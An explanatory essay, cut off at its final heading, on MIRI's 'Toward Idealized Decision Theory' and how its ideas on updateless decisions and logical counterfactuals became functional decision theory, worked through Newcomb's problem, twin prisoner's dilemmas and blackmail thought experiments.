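# MIRI's "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" and how it became functional decision theory

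## The question MIRI asked, and why the two standard theories did not answer it

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose given what it wants and believes. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and since the 1970s philosophers have argued mainly over two versions of it, the evidential and the causal. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that neither version could define the best decision available to an agent, even in theory, and that people should have such a definition before building machines smarter than themselves.

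Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to keep smarter-than-human AI in line with human interests. Their paper began as a technical report. *New report*, MIRI's December 2014 announcement, lists it as the second of six reports setting out the institute's research agenda. The first was about corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist correction by its operators. A shorter version of the paper went to a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, and the authors posted the long version to arXiv in July 2015, so later writers usually date it to that year.

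### A definition nobody could run

The case for the work starts from the concern that a system can behave well in every test and then meet a situation its builders never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein take their example from Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who in 2002 described an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program would have evolved one on a simulated circuit board, but it ran on real hardware and evolved a circuit that used the board's tracks as a crude radio to amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced that solution. A much more capable system would have many more such solutions available, and its mistakes could do much more harm.

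So the builders need some reason, beyond a record of good behaviour, to expect good decisions in untested situations. Soares and Fallenstein thought that this had to begin with a definition of a good decision. They wanted a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent within it and a set of preferences, and returns the best action available to that agent. The procedure could require unlimited computing power, because nobody would run it. It would define what practical methods should try to approximate.

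Soares and Fallenstein's (2014) overview of the whole agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, takes its precedent from chess. It cites Claude Shannon's 1950 account of ideal play, which is to lay out the full tree of possible moves and work backwards from the finished games. No computer can build that tree, yet every sensible chess program relies on the idea. The idea was not obvious beforehand. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. The analogy is fair, but it shows only that an ideal can help even when no one can carry it out. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields working devices came before the theory of them, but they think safety-critical work needs certain theoretical insights first.

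### What "if it had acted otherwise" means

On the face of it the definition is easy to give. List the available actions, work out the expected utility of each, and take the highest. Expected utility is the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(o) is how much the agent values outcome *o*. The probability of each outcome has to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He ignores the fact that studying raises his chance of passing.

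A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, and a complete description of the world already determines which one. Evaluating any other action requires a counterfactual, a description of what would happen if the agent took that action instead. Soares and Fallenstein set aside the question of which actions the agent "could" take and concentrated on how much else would change in a world where it acted differently. On their account, a theory of decision is largely a theory of how to construct these counterfactuals.

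Evidential decision theory (EDT) defines P(o if a) as the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). The agent starts with a probability distribution over everything, including its own action, and works out what it would expect if it learned that it had taken action *a*.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Soares and Fallenstein state it using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus, which represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a single node for the agent's action. To find out what *a* would cause, one cuts every arrow leading into that node, sets the node to *a*, and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream, leaving those upstream unchanged. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it do(a).

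Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reduce the disagreement between CDT and EDT to one term. Let *s* be a hidden fact about the world that the action does not affect. An EDT agent weighs each possible *s* by P(s | a), its probability given the action, while a CDT agent uses P(s). When the action carries no information about *s*, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree, as they do in most everyday decisions.

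### Newcomb's problem and the identical copy

The two standard theories recommend different choices in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

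Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a later MIRI paper, work through the sums. For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it is not:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the box. If the probability that the box is full is *p*, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor will normally have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

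Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over what it is. Philosophers are still divided. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* gives 39.0% and 31.2% for a survey in 2020.

The two theories can conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that they recommend different choices once the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005. Lewis's main point was that the problem doesn't need a predictor at all. It only needs some process that tends to match the agent's choice without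 being caused by it, such as the decision of another person who is in the same position and thinks along similar lines. Decisions in which something in the world depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's own reasoning are called Newcomblike problems.

Soares and Fallenstein chose the version that suits software best. Two identical deterministic programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each cares only about its own payoff, which comes first in every pair:

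| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither program's move causes the other's, so a CDT agent assigns the other program the same probability *p* of cooperating whichever move it is considering. Its expected payoff is 2*p* if it cooperates and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 if it defects. Defecting is better by one point at every value of *p*, so both programs defect, and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would have got if both had cooperated. Each agent's calculation includes an impossible case, in which one program cooperates and its exact duplicate defects. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this mistake arises because CDT accounts for causal connections but not logical ones.

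Players who cooperate can still do better on average when the opponent is not a perfect copy. If the opponent makes the same move 90% of the time, players who cooperate get an average payoff of 1.8, and players who defect get 1.2. Programmers who have read an agent's code might well predict its move that accurately.

Many philosophers accept the result and defend it. Lewis held that defecting is rational however sure the players are that they will choose alike, since each of them "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". The same defence applies to Newcomb's problem. When critics point out that people who take one box end up richer, causal theorists answer that the situation rewards irrationality. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the reply in terms of reference classes: among people who walk into a room with a full box,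 those who take both boxes do better, and the same is true among people who walk into a room with an empty one. On this view, it is irrelevant that one-boxers tend to walk into better rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can even grant that a rational person would, before the prediction, cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that the act is still irrational.

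The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lewis asks which act is best with the rest of the world held as it is. Soares and Fallenstein ask which program somebody should write. They grant that CDT is right to advise anyone who can alter one copy's code after the copying to make that copy defect. But a programmer choosing the code before the copying should make both copies cooperate, and a causal theorist can agree, because at that stage the choice of code causes both moves. So CDT can recommend building agents that do not follow CDT. A philosopher may find that tolerable, but it is much more awkward if CDT is supposed to be the standard for judging the agents' own decisions.

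### Evidential Blackmail

None of this makes EDT the better candidate. The usual objection is that an EDT agent will act to get good news even when the act does nothing to make the news true; Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and causes no infection, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so an EDT agent won't do it.

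Defenders of EDT answer such cases with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The parasite can influence the choice only through the agent's desires. An agent who feels the urge to stroke the kitten therefore already has the evidence of having the parasite, and acting on the urge adds no more. If this is right, EDT and CDT agree about stroking the kitten. Eells thought they also agreed on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Critics dispute the defence's assumption that agents know their own beliefs and desires and choose by them.

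Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that the defence does not reach. A program that trades on the stock market has grown rich. It gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty, who has the program's source code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if one of two things holds:

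- there is no scandal, and the program will pay on receiving the message; or
- there is a scandal, and the program will refuse.

The message explains the whole arrangement without disclosing which of the two is true.

An EDT agent that receives it reasons, "Given that I pay, there is no scandal and I lose $100 million. Given that I refuse, there is a scandal and I lose $150 million." So the agent pays. But the scandal has already either happened or not, and paying cannot change that. On a causal graph, no arrow runs from the payment to the scandal, so a CDT agent refuses.

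Counting the cases in which no message arrives shows how much a program loses by being disposed to pay. Such a program gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and pays $100 million. In the other 0.4% of cases, it gets no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or about $100.2 million. A program disposed to refuse faces the same risk of scandal but loses money only if there is one, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

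An advocate of EDT could still object that, among programs that actually receive the message, the payers end up $50 million better off. This is true, and it has the same form as the causal theorist's remark about people already standing in the room. But the objection leaves out that the researcher sent the message because the program would pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites and a letter, and rename it XOR Blackmail (XOR is the logician's "exactly one of the two"). They point out that the EDT agent pays even when it understands its own motives completely and knows in advance that it will pay. Isaacs and Levinstein, philosophers outside MIRI, agree that the case supports the charge of managing the news, though they prefer an example of their own with no exotic predictor. A prisoner faces torture if a hidden coin has landed tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds,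 red nine times in ten if the coin fell tails and one time in ten if it fell heads, and the captors wipe his memory between rounds. Whenever he sees red, he may pay a dollar to make any later flash red regardless of the coin. Since he may already be in the second round, deciding to pay is evidence that he also paid in the first, which makes the red light he sees weaker evidence of tails. In one version of the case, deciding to pay lowers his estimated chance of torture from 0.9 to about 0.867, even though it has no effect on how the coin landed.

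### Zero probabilities and transistors

Both theories also have a more basic difficulty, which may be the worse one for anyone hoping to specify an ideal procedure. EDT divides by P(a) when it conditions on an action a. If the agent has an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every action it will not take has probability zero, so the conditional probabilities for those actions are undefined and the agent cannot evaluate its alternatives.

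The natural repair is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Everitt and colleagues do this explicitly by requiring the agent's model to give every action some positive probability. But the agent's choice can then depend on where that probability comes from. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and will choose well only if a cosmic ray disturbs its circuits, so conditional on the good action, its hardware has malfunctioned. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with dollar amounts, in which the agent can take $1 or $100 and needs a $1,000 hospital check-up if a cosmic ray strikes it. If the agent correctly believes that it nearly always takes the $1, it treats taking the $100 as evidence that it was struck. It therefore expects a net loss of $900 from taking the $100, and takes the $1 instead.

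A CDT agent takes the $100, since choosing the larger sum does not cause cosmic rays. CDT runs into trouble earlier, when the graph is drawn. Pearl's method needs one node for the agent's action, but a sufficiently detailed description of a computer contains transistors, currents and heat, and nothing labelled "the action". Somebody has to draw a boundary around part of the machinery and treat what happens inside it as a single choice. Soares and Fallenstein put this objection ahead of the prisoner's dilemma. They doubted that the boundary would always be easy to find, for instance when a program spreads itself over several machines, and that the details inside it could always be safely ignored. Some actions take more computation than others, and a computer can overheat, so a model that replaces the transistors with a single node may leave out the fact that makes one of the actions a bad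 idea.

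## The 2015 paper's two proposals, and where they stopped

Soares and Fallenstein argued against building an agent with CDT or EDT and leaving it to repair the theory's faults itself. A capable agent does have a reason to improve how it makes decisions, since better decisions get it more of what it wants, and they agreed that an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove many of the faults. But they thought it would leave others in place, and might even pay to keep them.

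### What a CDT agent would change about itself

Their test case is the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, with two opportunities to rewrite the code:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play each other once.

At step 1, before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent change its code so that both copies cooperate, just as it would recommend to a programmer. If the agent doesn't consider the matter until step 3, the other copy already exists, and the agent can't change that copy's code by changing its own. CDT therefore recommends leaving the code alone and defecting. Both copies reason this way, and each gets 1 point.

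The agent has the same preferences and applies the same theory at both steps. The only difference is the point in time from which it works out the effects of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences and the instruction to maximise expected utility determine the best action only when combined with a method for constructing counterfactuals. They call this combination an optimization target, and CDT's target changes over time.

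A CDT agent that foresees the drift will stop it by replacing itself, at time *t*, with a program that always does what looks best according to the causal counterfactuals of time *t*. The new program does well in any Newcomblike problem that begins after *t*, but it still does badly in problems that began earlier, for instance because somebody had already copied the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, though they do not work through a case. They use two stories about blackmail to show that the remaining weakness could lead to large losses.

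### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Counterfactual Blackmail has the same rich trading program and perfect predictor as Evidential Blackmail. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the program can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only when quite sure the program will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares later used a version of this story under the name Mechanical Blackmail.

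Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw this, and would not have released it against a program that was certain to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein's first proposal is that an agent should choose among policies instead of single actions. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility, looks up what that policy assigns to the observation it has actually made, and does that. Here the observation that matters is the virus, and there are two policies to compare:

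- Pay on seeing the virus. The researcher releases it, and the agent loses $100 million.
- Refuse on seeing the virus. The researcher never releases it, and the agent loses nothing.

The agent adopts the policy of refusing and would stick to it even with the virus in front of it. Causal counterfactuals are good enough for this calculation because the agent evaluates its policies as if from a time before the researcher read the code, when the policy is one of the causes of the prediction.

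Soares and Fallenstein defend the seemingly perverse choice to ignore what one has just seen by saying that the agent is acting as if it could not tell whether it was seeing a real virus or was only part of the researcher's calculation about what it would do. They also argue that an agent loses nothing in general by choosing among policies, because one available policy is to always do whatever looks best after each observation. An agent that chooses among policies can therefore imitate an ordinary agent, but an ordinary agent cannot always imitate it.

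That argument concerns the average over all the situations the agent might meet, and an agent can still lose in one of them. If the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against a program that refuses, the program loses $150 million, when paying would have cost it $100 million. Suppose the researcher always attacks programs that would pay, and attacks a fraction *q* of those that would refuse. Refusing then costs 150*q* million dollars on average, which is less than the $100 million cost of paying as long as *q* is below two thirds.

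### Blackmail with the original source code

Retro Blackmail is the same story except that the researcher has the agent's original source code, stolen before the agent could alter itself. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher therefore has to predict from the old code whether the agent will commit itself to refusing.

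An agent that would make the commitment is safe, because the researcher can see that it would. But a CDT agent won't make it. Throughout the agent's existence, the researcher's copy of its code is a separate object that nothing the agent does can causally change. So the agent assigns a fixed probability *q* to the release of the virus, whatever it decides about itself. A policy of paying then has an expected cost of 100*q* million dollars, and refusing has an expected cost of 150*q* million, so paying looks better for every *q* above zero. Choosing a whole policy does not help, because the agent still uses causal counterfactuals to compare policies. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent certain of being blackmailed might give up $49 million to avoid a patch that would make it refuse, since it expects the patch to cost it $50 million.

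The programmers could have prevented this by writing the refusal into the original code, and a causal decision theorist could have advised them to. So the case counts mainly against leaving the agent to repair itself. An agent that starts with CDT will not correct this fault later, however capable it becomes.

### Changing the algorithm's output wherever it runs

The second proposal replaces causal counterfactuals with what Soares and Fallenstein call logical counterfactuals. When a CDT agent considers refusing, it imagines a world in which its hardware produces a different output and everything the hardware does not affect stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein want it to imagine instead that its decision *algorithm* gives a different output, so that every system running the algorithm also behaves differently, including an identical opponent and the copy the blackmailer is studying.

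In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the agent now compares a world in which both programs cooperate, worth 2 points, with one in which both defect, worth 1, and it cooperates. It doesn't consider the case in which only one cooperates. In Retro Blackmail, the agent reasons that if it commits to refusing, the instance of it that the researcher is examining will do the same, so the researcher won't blackmail it.

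An updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses whole policies and compares them by logical counterfactuals. The idea began with Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai (2009) imagined an AI that knows its own source code, S, and receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI should ask what would follow if S returned one output on that input instead of another. Any program that calls S, or a different routine logically equivalent to S, would run differently. Dai treated the physical universe as one such program, with S running somewhere inside it.

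The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not discard the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In Counterfactual Mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. The updateless agent still counts the tails case. Being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so it pays.

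Soares and Fallenstein attribute both of their proposals to Dai's 2009 theory, but the idea of choosing a whole policy came slightly later. In the original post, the agent chooses the best output for the one input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall plan. In *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), a review of this work, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor traces the change to a follow-up in which Dai reported a counterexample. Suppose that one copy of a program receives input 1, another receives input 2, and they win a prize only if their answers differ. A copy choosing alone has no reason to prefer either answer, but a policy such as "say A on input 1 and B on input 2" wins every time.

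McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the corrected version as a formula. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where *E* ranges over the ways the world might run, U(E) is how much the agent values each of them, and M(f, E) is how probable the agent thinks *E* is if it implements *f*. It does this before looking at any input, and afterwards only looks up the answer. The number of mappings is enormous. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already more than 10^300 of them. This is no objection to UDT as a definition, but Diffractor blames it in part for the slow progress towards an algorithm that a computer could run.

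Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating in 1994 the choice of whole policies, and say that in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. For logical counterfactuals they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012), who arrived at the idea independently.

### A graph with logical connections

Neither proposal is a definition until someone specifies what else changes when an algorithm's output changes. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015), the shorter conference version of the paper, connects this to a problem philosophers already knew. A fixed program gives a fixed output on a given input, so supposing that it gave a different one means supposing something logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible.

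Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. People can explain how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Their explanation would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP. But in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so after such a proof, "if P equalled NP, encryption would be stronger than ever" would follow just as well.

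The first proposal adapts Pearl's causal graphs by adding a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything the algorithm determines. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, these arrows lead to both players' moves. To evaluate a policy, one sets the algorithm's node to that policy, works out the effects on the rest of the graph and records the expected utility.

Nobody knew how to draw such a graph from a description of the physical world. CDT already needs someone to mark off part of the machinery as "the action". UDT also needs a way to recognise which algorithm a piece of machinery is running, so that it can find the other copies. The opponent's program might be in a different programming language, or its author might have disguised it.

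Finding exact copies would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating still earns more on average, 1.6 points against 1.4 for defecting. To get that answer, the graph must show that the opponent's move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. This opponent refers to the agent directly, but other programs may resemble the agent's algorithm without mentioning it, or rely on a rough model of the agent's behavior. The graph would have to show how much each of them changes when the algorithm's node does, and no one had a rule for working that out.

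### Searching for proofs

The other attempt does without the graph. It treats the environment as a program, E(), that contains the agent's algorithm, A(), and computes the outcome. UDT then looks for proofs of statements of the form

A() = π → E() = o

which means "if the algorithm outputs policy π, the outcome is *o*". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that is also strong enough for reasoning about programs. UDT starts with the best outcome and tries each policy in turn, then moves on to the next best outcome, and returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. To know whether a proof exists it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given computation will ever finish. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they are offering a definition and not a program to run.

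The method builds on work by Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, two contributors to LessWrong. Its main appeal is that nobody has to locate the agent within E(). E() contains every copy of the agent, however hard to recognize, so any proof about E() also covers those copies.

Soares and Fallenstein show how the search runs on Retro Blackmail, leaving out the agent's chance to rewrite itself. The outcome is $0 if there is no blackmail, −$100 million if the agent is blackmailed and pays, and −$150 million if it is blackmailed and refuses.

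1. UDT looks for a proof that Pay leads to 0. If A() outputs Pay, so does the instance that the researcher examines, and the researcher releases the virus. The outcome is not 0, so there is no such proof.
2. UDT looks for a proof that Refuse leads to 0. If A() outputs Refuse, so does the researcher's instance, and the researcher never releases the virus. There is a proof, so UDT returns Refuse.

The search stops there, before reaching −100 and −150, the only two outcomes that a CDT agent compares once the virus is out.

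### When a false premise proves too much

The first step of that search worked only if there was no proof that Pay leads to 0. But in formal logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So if Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent will not pay, it can also prove that paying leads to 0, or to any other outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein show the problem with a simple agent, a program that always outputs Low. Its three options, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. When UDT evaluates which option would have been best for this agent, it should return High. UDT first searches for an option that provably leads to 3. Because the program provably never outputs Med, the statement "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3" is provable. UDT therefore returns Med if it checks Med before High. If it checks High first, it returns the right answer, but only because of the order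 of the list.

The algorithm avoids this trap when it evaluates its own options. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that UDT will not choose some policy π. It could then also prove that π leads to the best outcome, so the search would end before UDT considered any worse outcome. As long as the axioms prove only truths, UDT could not return π, so it would return a different policy that really does lead to the best outcome. So either UDT gets the best possible outcome, or no misleading proofs of this kind exist.

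Soares and Fallenstein take this result from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a research associate at MIRI. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that go through the possible outcomes of each action in a fixed order that they know. He proved that only a search that looks for the best possible outcome first guarantees the best result in every environment of the simple type he considered. With any other order, an agent can prove that it will not take a good action and then, because of that proof, not take it. The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes $5 when it could have had $10, is the standard example.

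Looking for the best outcome first has the same effect as a rule that Nesov had suggested, nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that follows this rule. The agent first checks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if there is one, it immediately takes that action. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof can exist if the axioms are reliable. Slepnev showed that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

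Benson-Tilsen was unhappy with the rule because an agent that follows it sabotages its knowledge of itself. He could not say whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could delete it, and he doubted that the rule would carry over to agents that reason with probabilities.

UDT's mistake about Low is a failure because Soares and Fallenstein had set out to define a procedure that takes *any* agent in an environment and returns the best action available to it. The mistake might not matter if UDT only had to choose well for itself. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure, though, that asking for the best action made sense in such a simple case. They asked whether, if a program that can only output Low counts as an agent, a rock with "Low" written on it does too.

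### The human who writes 9

The proof search can also give a poor result without making a logical mistake. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that UDT is very good at prediction, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for 1, which it does.

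The human has less insight than the agent but goes home with $9. A UDT agent does not update on what it observes, but it treats whatever it can deduce as settled, and it can deduce the human's 9. Refusing worked in the blackmail cases because the threat depended on the agent's policy. Here the human could rely on the agent's tendency to make the best of a number it has already deduced, without predicting the agent in detail.

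Soares and Fallenstein also pointed out that UDT needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome, and there may be no such proof when chance is involved. The natural fix is to compute expected utility conditional on A() = π. But an agent that can work out its own output assigns probability zero to every other output, so it has the same problem as EDT.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggested that a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Someone can know the rules of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program will output, and so can still assign some probability to outputs it won't produce. No satisfactory theory existed in 2015. Dai had faced the same problem in 2009 and relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to supply the probabilities. In 2023, Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still listed the definition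 of logical counterfactuals as an unsolved problem.

### If the problem proved too hard

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that there might be no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, or that people might build smarter-than-human systems before anyone found one. Their fallback, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was to have the system work out which decision theory humans would want if they had more time to think.

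The system would have to make decisions while working this out, and its builders would need some reason to trust those decisions. Soares and Fallenstein were not confident that existing decision theory could provide one. Even builders content to start with CDT would first have to fill the gaps in its definition. If the agent was to choose whole policies, they would also have to specify what counts as an observation.

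## Functional decision theory and the philosophers' objections, 2017 onward

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the idea of logical counterfactuals to philosophers under a new name, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome.

### Two calculators

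Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other will show 7336 too, although neither affects the other and their designs may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both calculators "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute. A fault in one calculator could still make the displays differ, so subjunctive dependence can be strong but imperfect.

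If both calculators are pink, that is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Causal dependence, by contrast, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause, since aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves could build a calculator that gives the same answer.

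In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accurate model of the agent corresponds to the second calculator. When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines its decision function also giving that output in the predictor's model, which would leave the opaque box empty. It therefore takes only the opaque box.

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. The lesion doesn't model anybody's decisions, so an FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must either take two boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even CDT treats the two cases differently when an agent can commit in advance. A CDT agent would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction, but it would see no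 point in committing not to smoke.

### Moving the point of intervention

CDT and FDT can use the same mathematics. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, *x* the agent's observations and V the value of the outcome. Each theory picks the action *a* that gives the highest expected value:

- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

A CDT agent sets the node for its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the node for the output of its decision function given P, G and *x*. Arrows run from that node to the act and to anything else that depends on the function, such as a prediction. A CDT agent also uses *x* to update its probabilities, but an FDT agent uses *x* only to select which node to set. The FDT agent therefore still gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out, as UDT does.

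The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, shows the effect. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, again right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see both boxes full take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

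An FDT agent compares two outputs for the input "both boxes full". Let *q* be the probability that it takes both boxes when it sees the second one empty.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) Even if *q* is 1, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent leaves $1,000 that it can see and could safely take.

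Yudkowsky and Soares make this seem less strange with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent knows it would have no reason to pay once in the city, so it cannot honestly promise to, and it gets left behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the ride. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs have the same structure as in the transparent Newcomb problem, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases depend too much on framing. They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because it expects to lose money by seeing what is in them.

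### What the new version left out

Soares and Fallenstein had been looking for a definition of good decisions that AI builders could use. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that FDT "may be the correct normative theory of rational choice" and discussed AI only in a paragraph near the end.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that makes a logical sentence true and adjusts everything else to fit. They admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator, and instead require that the agent be given a graph showing what changes when its function's output changes. They defend this by noting that CDT needs a causal graph too. But Pearl had worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody had done the same for logical dependence, a gap they call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. FDT's equation therefore gives an answer only after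 someone has supplied the account of logical dependence that MIRI was looking for in the 2015 paper.

The choice of whole policies moved to two footnotes, where the authors say they prefer it but think it matters only in problems with several agents. The search for proofs, which had the advantage of not needing a graph, disappeared.

The standard of success also changed. FDT can't do best in every problem, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They knew of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they had no formal definition of fairness. One difficulty in defining it is a game in which somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy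 does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet an FDT agent is always punished and a CDT agent might not be.

### Rejection, and a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*

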